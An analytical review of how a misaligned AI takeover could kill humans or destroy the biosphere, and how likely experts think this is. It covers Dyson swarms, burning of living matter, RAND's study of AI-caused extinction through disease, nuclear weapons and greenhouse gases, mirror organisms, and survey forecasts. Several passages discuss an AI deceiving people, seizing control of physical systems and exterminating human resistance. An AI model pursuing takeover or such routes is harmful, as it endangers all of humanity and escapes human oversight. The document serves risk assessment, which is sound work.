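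Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how competition for land might kill nearly everyone without anybody intending it. They classify omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends it: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, AI systems themselves, or nobody. In the scenario where nobody intends it, language models take over business correspondence, and robots become common and then gain legal rights. Robots come to produce and consume most of the world's goods, while humans become a minority with little money and few votes. In region after region, farming earns less than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines builds up. People protest, machines kill those who turn violent, and most of the rest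 starve within a few years of the end of farming.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote the story to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they attach no probability to it. Their dates, with humanoid robots commonplace from 2027 and taking over the workforce in 2030, look much too early. As farmland shrinks, food becomes more expensive, which ordinarily makes farming profitable again. Solar farms would keep replacing fields only if hungry people had no money to bid for the land and no government willing to protect it. The story therefore depends on humans having already lost power, gradually and perhaps without noticing. If they have, the story requires no technology more exotic than capable robots and a great many solar panels.

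Covering nearly all land with panels would go beyond human extinction, because the panels would replace forests and grassland. Life in the sea might largely survive, but most species of animals and plants live on land, so the result would probably count as destroying the biosphere.

### Taking the sunlight

An industry that moved into space to escape the heat might do more damage to life on Earth than one that stayed. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of it. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly a civilisation could capture most of the rest. They were studying how easily aliens could have colonised other galaxies, but their calculation applies equally well to machines from Earth.

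Armstrong and Sandberg's design is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. At first, one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface powers machines that mine rock, turn it into collectors and launch them into orbit. Those collectors beam energy back to power more mining. They assume that the collectors use a third of the sunlight that falls on them, a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, half of Mercury is usable, and turning rock into working collectors takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

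Energy is no obstacle, because pulling Mercury apart takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in roughly 80 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that exponential growth makes most of the details unimportant, since a poor estimate of efficiency adds only a few more rounds. The five-year step matters more, and doubling it would nearly double the total time. The design also assumes that machines can run the whole operation, including repairs, without people. There is some evidence from nature that this is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. But in a 1980 engineering design for a space probe, the part that did the copying weighed about 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy, largely because it gathered fuel slowly.

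Armstrong and Sandberg thought that self-replicating machines and AI would plausibly arrive within the next few millennia. For a swarm to be complete by 2100, the mining would have to start by about 2068, after someone or something had developed the machines and got them to Mercury. That seems far-fetched for human engineers, but much less so if a superintelligence arrives in the next decade or two and does a great deal of research in a few years. Whether the timetable is plausible then depends almost entirely on how capable one thinks such a system would be.

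A full swarm of solar collectors would stop photosynthesis on Earth, although the planet might not freeze. The collectors would have to release the energy they absorbed as heat, so unless they sent it elsewhere, Earth would receive about as much power as before. But that power would arrive as infrared radiation from objects at several hundred degrees, which plants cannot use for photosynthesis. Because the last stage of construction is so fast, the sky might look nearly normal until a few years before the swarm was complete.

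The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs also darkened the sky, but seeds, spores and scavengers with enough food survived until the light returned. A permanent swarm would keep the light from returning. Forests and plankton would die, followed by everything that feeds on them. Some animals around deep-sea vents, where microbes live on chemical energy, might survive until the water there ran short of oxygen, which ultimately comes from photosynthesis. Bacteria in deep rock would be largely unaffected, so the collapse of complex life would fall well short of sterilising the planet.

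A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this gap would reduce the builders' energy by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if they darkened the Earth, it would be out of indifference or choice rather than engineering need.

### Living things as fuel

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI systems with their own intent to kill, the systems first build an economy that can run without people. They then harvest the biosphere, including humans, as building material and fuel for new carbon-based machines. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might burn living things simply because their energy would speed up its other plans. He estimates, quoting the number from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times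 as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it.

Soares's figure is about right for land but too high for the planet as a whole. All living things together contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in trees and other land plants. Burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules, which is less than two days of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Spread over the land alone, that energy equals six or seven days of sunlight per square metre. The open sea has so little living matter that burning it would hardly be worthwhile.

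Whether this amount of energy is worth collecting depends on when the AI wants it. It equals about 30 years of present human energy use, so an AI with few power plants of its own might find it useful in the first years after a takeover. A machine economy a thousand times the size of today's would use it up in 12 days, and a Dyson swarm would collect the same amount from the sun in about a twentieth of a millisecond. These figures don't account for the work of cutting, drying and transporting the biomass. Living things would also be of limited value as building material, since the sea contains some seventy times as much carbon in dissolved form.

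So burning the forests might look attractive for a short time, and doing it would take little beyond today's technology and a very large number of robots. The fires would kill most life on land and raise the carbon dioxide in the air by more than half, at least until the sea absorbed some of it. Burning every living thing would consume only about a thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

### Killing on purpose

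Public discussion mostly concerns attacks on people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons, and a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure. A worldwide failure of power grids would kill a great many people but do other species little harm.

In 2025, a three-person team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. It then tried to disprove this by considering how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or heating of the climate to cause extinction.

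The team expected that using every nuclear weapon would be a catastrophe, but that some people would survive. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Exploding all of them over the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the dinosaur-killing asteroid did, and there are too few to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The RAND team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, while the people who maintained its power supply were also dying. The team could not decide whether this was a likely route to extinction, and would not rule it out.

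Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions didn't qualify as an extinction threat, but some greenhouse gases are far more potent. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where humans could live. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" but acknowledges that it is unclear how AI would contribute.

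A RAND report concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep itself running without humans. The report also considered combinations of methods. For example, a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

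Critics of the study argue that it should have considered an AI that had already taken over. A conqueror seldom has to kill a population to control it. In May 1940, German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered soon afterwards. Once in control, an AI could kill people by any method, over any length of time, and could order or pay humans to help. Critics also point out that a superintelligence would not be limited to three methods that people had already thought of.

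The objection about control seems right, and it matters because the danger to the biosphere arises mostly after a takeover, when several of RAND's obstacles disappear. An AI in charge of the chemical industry, for example, would not need to hide what it was making. It would still have to keep its machines running without people, which no present system could do. The objection about unknown methods is harder to weigh because it may well be true, but studying particular methods could never refute it.

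RAND assessed the threat to people, so its conclusions need adapting for other species. Engineered diseases would leave nearly all other species unharmed. A full nuclear exchange would do less damage than the asteroid did, and complex life recovered from that. Greenhouse gases are a greater threat to other species than either of these, because heat that drove humans from every refuge, including the poles, would also kill most other large land animals. The warming would continue long enough after the factories stopped to reach deep into the sea, whereas waste heat fades once the machines shut down. Of all the routes that rely on existing industrial chemistry, this one comes closest to destroying the biosphere. Machines could easily manufacture the gases within this century, but the slower death of the deep sea might take longer.

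### Organisms that nothing can eat

Some biologists worry about *mirror organisms*, a danger that would need hardly any industry because they would reproduce by themselves. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in mirror-image forms, just as a left hand mirrors a right one, but all known organisms use the same version. A mirror organism would have every such molecule reversed. Enzymes and immune defences depend on the shape of these molecules, so a mirror organism might escape many of the things that keep ordinary microbes in check.

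Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that mirror organisms could spread uncontrollably and crowd out other life, "in the worst case even destroying all life on earth". The Irish Times (2026) reported the phrase as part of a general warning about individuals making biological weapons, but Amodei was referring specifically to mirror life. His broader worry about biological weapons concerns attacks that might kill millions of people.

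Amodei says there is substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create mirror organisms and what they would do. A group of prominent scientists warned about them in 2024, and the accompanying report said mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "the next one to few decades". Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than today's might produce them much sooner. He is writing about people misusing AI, but a misaligned AI in control could also create mirror organisms, and its machines would be immune to them.

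If mirror organisms spread as widely as Amodei fears, they could kill plants and animals in many habitats at once, on land and in the sea, this century. Nobody knows whether they would find enough usable food, or whether ordinary organisms would adapt to them. They would not sterilise the planet, because the mirror organisms themselves would remain widespread.

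## Would an AI in control spare the living world?

An AI that had taken control could build its factories in space and leave the Earth much as it is, even if it had the means to ruin it. Some "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, think a superintelligence would obviously do this, because the Solar System is so large that the Earth's resources hardly matter. Yudkowsky (2024) argues against them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

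### The price of sunlight

Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce the builders' energy by only one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). That is the fraction of the sky that the Earth fills as seen from the Sun, r²/4d², where r is the Earth's radius (6.4 × 10⁶ metres) and d is its distance from the Sun (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres). Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault's wealth doesn't make him send $77 to any stranger who asks.

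The $77 figure assumes a gap that follows the Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't turn aside as the Earth passed, they would have to leave clear the whole thin ring that it sweeps out in a year. That ring covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere around the Sun, nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap, which raises the price in Arnault's terms to about $7 million. Even this is too low for a swarm near Mercury's orbit, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point. Collectors that close in would have to leave about 0.7% of the sphere open to keep the whole Sun in view from the Earth all year, although others farther out could catch most of the light that missed the planet.

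Yudkowsky argues that it hardly matters how little an AI would have to give up to spare the living world, because a powerful mind won't part with even a tiny share of its wealth for something it has no interest in. The billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily afford a $77 cookie, but whether he buys it depends almost entirely on whether he wants it.

Several readers of Yudkowsky thought Arnault was a poor example. One estimated that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the amount in Yudkowsky's comparison. Another replied that Arnault chooses the causes he gives to, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. A third thought that people would be asking only to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. None of these comments refutes Yudkowsky's narrow point that the size of the Solar System protects nobody unless the AI has some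 wish to spare the Earth.

He also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight when a few power plants might satisfy it. He argues that companies would consider an unambitious AI a failure and build another, so one ambitious system is enough. A lazy AI might also build a more ambitious one to work for it. He adds that training probably produces a jumble of desires. If ninety-nine are easy to satisfy but the hundredth can always be satisfied a little further with more energy, the system still has a reason to surround the Sun and capture all its light.

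Game-playing programs are some evidence that a highly capable AI wouldn't necessarily take as much as it could. One reader recalled that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, often gave up points near the end of a game and won by the smallest possible margin. Its training rewarded winning, regardless of the margin. But AlphaGo had a single goal, which winning one game satisfied completely. A system with a hundred goals would avoid taking more than it needed only if every one of them could be satisfied completely.

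### Why trade might not help

People might hope to trade with an AI for the sunlight they need. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, a result called *comparative advantage*. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia spends 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

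The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land and stay alive, but Freedonia might gain far more by taking the land. After cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but for most of them that work was soon worth less than the hay they ate, and many were slaughtered.

Growing one person's food takes about 1,900 square metres of cropland, and solar panels on the same land would supply nearly 90 kilowatts of electricity. To earn the use of that land, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than the machines that electricity could run. Most wild species would be in a worse position, since they have nothing to sell and can't bargain. Trade would protect them only if people stayed rich enough to buy their habitat.

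If an AI built as fast as possible, heat and habitat loss would follow without any decision to cause them, and avoiding them would take effort. One reader argued that an easy action may still not be worthwhile. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica and doesn't, and an AI might likewise find that killing people isn't worthwhile. That seems right about deliberate killing, for which the AI would have to go out of its way, but it doesn't apply to the side effects of building.

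### How slight a preference would be enough

Christiano argues that sparing the living world would take an AI little effort. In a comment on Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. An AI developing at full speed would wreck the human habitat along the way, but he guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, including protecting the environment and even respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

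Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached similar figures in 2025. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would matter to an AI that wants to expand across the universe, because cosmic expansion puts roughly one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. Greenblatt therefore estimates that keeping people alive would reduce the resources the AI could ever own by well under a billionth.

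Sparing the Earth would mean giving up a five-billionth of the reachable galaxies, which is still a few whole galaxies. Whether an AI would do so depends on the form of its preference. An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for minor causes, however much it had, would readily give them up. An AI that valued the Earth at some fixed amount would compare that amount with what a few galaxies could do for its main goal, and would probably not spare the Earth. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar distinction between caring a little and caring enough.

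Greenblatt sees two broad sources for a sufficient preference, one of which is that the AI might care a little. Training leaves a system with a messy collection of aims, and people feature heavily in the data it learns from. Christiano doubts that anyone can be confident such an AI would be wholly indifferent to the civilisation that built it.

The other source is trade. An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep humans alive because some aliens could want humans to exist and offer something in return. *Acausal trade* is a version of this idea in which the parties never communicate, and each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilisation simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have taken control, and rewards the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind.

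Soares finds at least some of this reasoning about distant partners confused, though he accepts that an AI might plausibly store records of human brains to sell to aliens. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects the result to be a facsimile. He suggests that people who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI fond of living things could do the same, and the forests it kept might be unrecognisable.

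Even a real preference might change nothing. Greenblatt describes three ways in which it could fail:

- **Impatience.** If the AI discounts the future steeply, a month's delay may cost it far more than a millionth of what it values. Such an AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover, and more reason to accept a deal with humans instead.
- **Competition.** Several AIs might be racing one another to expand. A month that costs them almost nothing collectively could cost any one of them a large share of the total. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict of this kind was the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
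- **Neglect.** The AI might care slightly and never get round to acting on it. Human organisations are bad at tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, although an AI running an enormous industry might be better at them.

### How many people would die?

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about 50% of people would die on average and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

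He starts with industrial expansion, the first of three causes he considers. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive fails, so the chance that a slight motive exists and works is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. After a small further reduction in the risk for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he ends with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

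| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly 50%.

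Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The estimates also change easily. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50% chance that an AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to 20%. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but rejected its main input, an 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. The commenter would not go above 10 to 15%, with most of that coming from possible trade with aliens and only about 1% from preferences learned in training. Giving a superintelligence a concern for people that lasts without turning into something grotesque would, the commenter argued, be a great achievement in alignment, and developers capable of it would probably have prevented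 the takeover. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance of a slight motive that works from about 70% to 12%.

So the disagreement is nearly all about one number, and there is little evidence for what it is. The commenter seems too confident that concern for people must be all or nothing. Current models show a good deal of apparent concern for people alongside serious misbehaviour, so partial success at alignment is at least possible. Nobody knows whether that concern would survive in an AI that could reflect on and change its own goals.

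### Almost nobody or almost everybody

Greenblatt's average covers a range of outcomes. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Levin argued in 2026 that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or practically all of them, and that outcomes in between are very unlikely.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. People who saw the oceans about to boil would resist, and either they would stop the AI before it was strong enough or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Resistance also tends to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army protects civilians from genocide until it loses. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, because few combinations of speed and angle are deadly to only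 half the passengers.

He also doubts that an AI would calculate how many galaxies it would give up by letting humans survive. He writes that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or self-consciously malicious persona. An AI like that might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance of fewer deaths than that. These odds are not conditional on a takeover. He separately says that about 89% of people would die on average if AI took over. The two estimates are consistent if takeover is about 37% likely, because (29 + half of 8) ÷ 37 is 89%. On that reading, the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant, given a takeover, is 29 ÷ 37, or 78%.

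The argument about resistance is good for the takeover itself, and it should probably raise Greenblatt's figure for deaths from that cause. The airliner comparison is weaker, because a crash is over in a second, whereas an AI could stop killing once its opponents gave up, as most human conquerors have done. Levin would answer that human conquerors wanted subjects and workers, and that an AI would have no use for either.

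### Saving people without saving the Earth

All these estimates are about people. Greenblatt's most relevant remark for other species is that an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. It might also scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, known as *uploads*. Uploads would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Keeping people physically alive would use more, and preserving the Earth would use the most, though still probably less than a billionth.

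Sparing people would take far less energy than sparing the planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is Yudkowsky's figure for keeping humanity alive. That is about 4% of the energy people use today and 1/150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. An AI with machines to make food and cool the air could supply that energy almost anywhere.

Ecosystems need the planet's whole surface to stay within narrow limits. Fusion-powered machines could use only about 80 times as much energy as people do now before their waste heat warmed the Earth by more than 1 °C. An economy growing 30% a year would reach that level in 17 years. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat but would take land from ecosystems. An AI that cared about ecosystems would have to slow its growth or move its industry into space early, while one that cared only about human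 bodies could build shelters and keep growing.

The outcome therefore depends on what the AI cares about. The commenter who gave 10 to 15% described an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand from each star it uses. It would lose more by killing eight billion people than it would gain from using the Solar System, so it would spare them, but it places no value on forests or whales. An AI that also cared about what people want would be much more likely to keep the Earth, since most people would hate to lose it. One that cared about animals for their own sake might keep the Earth even after killing the humans.

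For a similar reason, payment would not reliably protect wildlife. A trading partner that wanted knowledge of life on Earth could get most of it without a living planet, since the genomes of ten million species would fit on a few hundred ordinary hard drives.

Other motives endanger only people. Soares points out that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them. A reply to his essay argued that having superintelligent police watch over people would take very few resources. No other species poses that threat, so an AI that got rid of humanity for this reason could leave the forests standing, at least until it wanted the land.

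Biosphere destruction is therefore not simply a rarer version of human extinction. Some futures contain both. The difference between the two probabilities comes entirely from the futures that contain only one:

P(biosphere destroyed) − P(humans extinct) = P(biosphere destroyed, some humans alive) − P(humans extinct, biosphere survives)

With Greenblatt's numbers, the first term on the right could easily be the larger. Suppose industry ruins the Earth in the 25% of takeovers where he expects it to kill a large share of humanity, and that in a third of the remaining 75% the AI shelters people but still ruins the Earth. Biosphere destruction is then 50% likely given a takeover, twice his figure for extinction. If the AI did this in only one in twenty of the remaining cases, the likelihood would be about 29%. Both fractions are illustrative, because Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano give no number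 for the biosphere.

With Levin's numbers, the second term probably matters more. Human extinction or near-extinction is 78% likely after a takeover, mostly because the AI would want to end resistance, so biosphere destruction could be as likely only if nearly every AI that wiped out humanity went on to ruin the planet. Many would if they were indifferent to nature and expanded on Earth. But an AI that moved most of its industry into space early, or had no interest in rapid growth, might leave the planet to the other species.

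A deadline of 2100 also lowers the estimate for the biosphere more than the estimate for people. Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. An engineered disease could kill most people within months, but heating the sea takes decades even with enormous power. A takeover late in the century might therefore not leave enough time to destroy most complex life before 2100.

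## How likely do experts and forecasters think it is?

Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates are their own judgements, and most apply only if an AI has already taken control. Surveys collect many more people's views, and their estimates usually cover every step required, including someone building such an AI.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For the newest survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 people, all of whom had published or contributed to AI research, from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and only 29% expected it to be bad. At least one respondent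 in ten must therefore have found the risk plausible and still expected AI to be good for humanity.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds. Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, they gave an average chance of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and copying themselves, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,300, or $100 billion of financial damage, so a bad enough cyberattack would count even if nobody died.

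The largest survey suggests that few AI researchers worry most about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology.

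That may well be right about researchers' priorities, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also leaves out some closely related fears. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, another 4% of answers were about aligning and controlling AI, and 1% were about people losing their power to act. One answer could fall under several headings, so these percentages can't simply be added together.

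The best-known figures come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. On a different question, which assumed that AI outperformed humans at all tasks, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That share was as high as 51% with other wordings.

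Grace's group, AI Impacts, asked randomly chosen parts of the sample three versions of the extinction question and lists the results in its *FAQ*. The median was 5% with or without a 100-year limit, but 10% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. The increase can't reflect a considered judgement, since losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. People probably give higher numbers when a question suggests how the disaster would happen.

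Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. This is a good defence against the charge that worried researchers skewed the result, but it gives less support to the number itself. If people who have hardly thought about the subject also say 5%, respondents may just be using it to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

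### Forecasting studies

Forecasters with a record of accuracy might do better. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 for specialists in particular risks and for "superforecasters", people who had predicted events accurately over short periods. Ezra Karger of the institute says in *#200*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of the world's people within five years.

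The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, which the institute defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. It isn't obvious whom to believe. The specialists knew more about AI, but 42% of the tournament's experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had the better record, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a few years. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released.

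The institute then tried to settle the disagreement by bringing together 22 people from the two camps. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find out what they disagreed about, but neither side moved far towards the other. So the disagreement doesn't seem to come from one side having missed an argument that the other knew.

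Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results for May and June 2026, the most recent expert probabilities for a disaster on this scale. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that a catastrophe caused by AI would kill more than 10% of people within five years, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

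| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone unsure how fast AI will improve should presumably put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 10%. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. Catastrophes here include those that don't involve an AI with goals of its own, such as a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help, if it killed enough people.

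### When superintelligence might arrive

The claim about the biosphere also depends on somebody building superintelligence before 2100, but most experts who forecast dates forecast AGI instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

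Superintelligence would come later, though perhaps not by much. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who expected it less than 30 years after human-level AI. Adding 30 years to 2065 gives 2095. This crude combination of two surveys implies a roughly 60% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and the chance would be higher if AI sped up its own development.

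Other groups expect AGI much sooner:

- At an invitation-only meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median date among 59 attendees was 2033, for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs.
- Most of the 111 people in Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected systems like AGI within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards.
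- In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 5.9% thought superintelligence did, but 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The last result looks odd until one remembers that a system can pass one person's definition of AGI and fail another's.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has been the most definite. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But the group has also published its uncertainty. In January 2026, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

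Forecasts of AI progress can be checked, unlike forecasts of extinction, and recent ones have tended to be too slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts guessed that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Two cases are not many, but they are a reason to think the panel's date for AGI is too late. They also make its "slow" scenario less likely, which favours the higher of its estimates for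 a catastrophe.

### People who build AI, and people who doubt the danger

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, backed him up and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He called this a personal view and later said the risk from present models is low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. His colleague Samuel Marks said concern generally rises with seniority at AI companies, according to Common Dreams.

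Other insiders have given numerical estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates from Marcus Williams and Geoffrey Irving. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* reports one from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes Amodei and Yoshua Bengio.

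| Person | When | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
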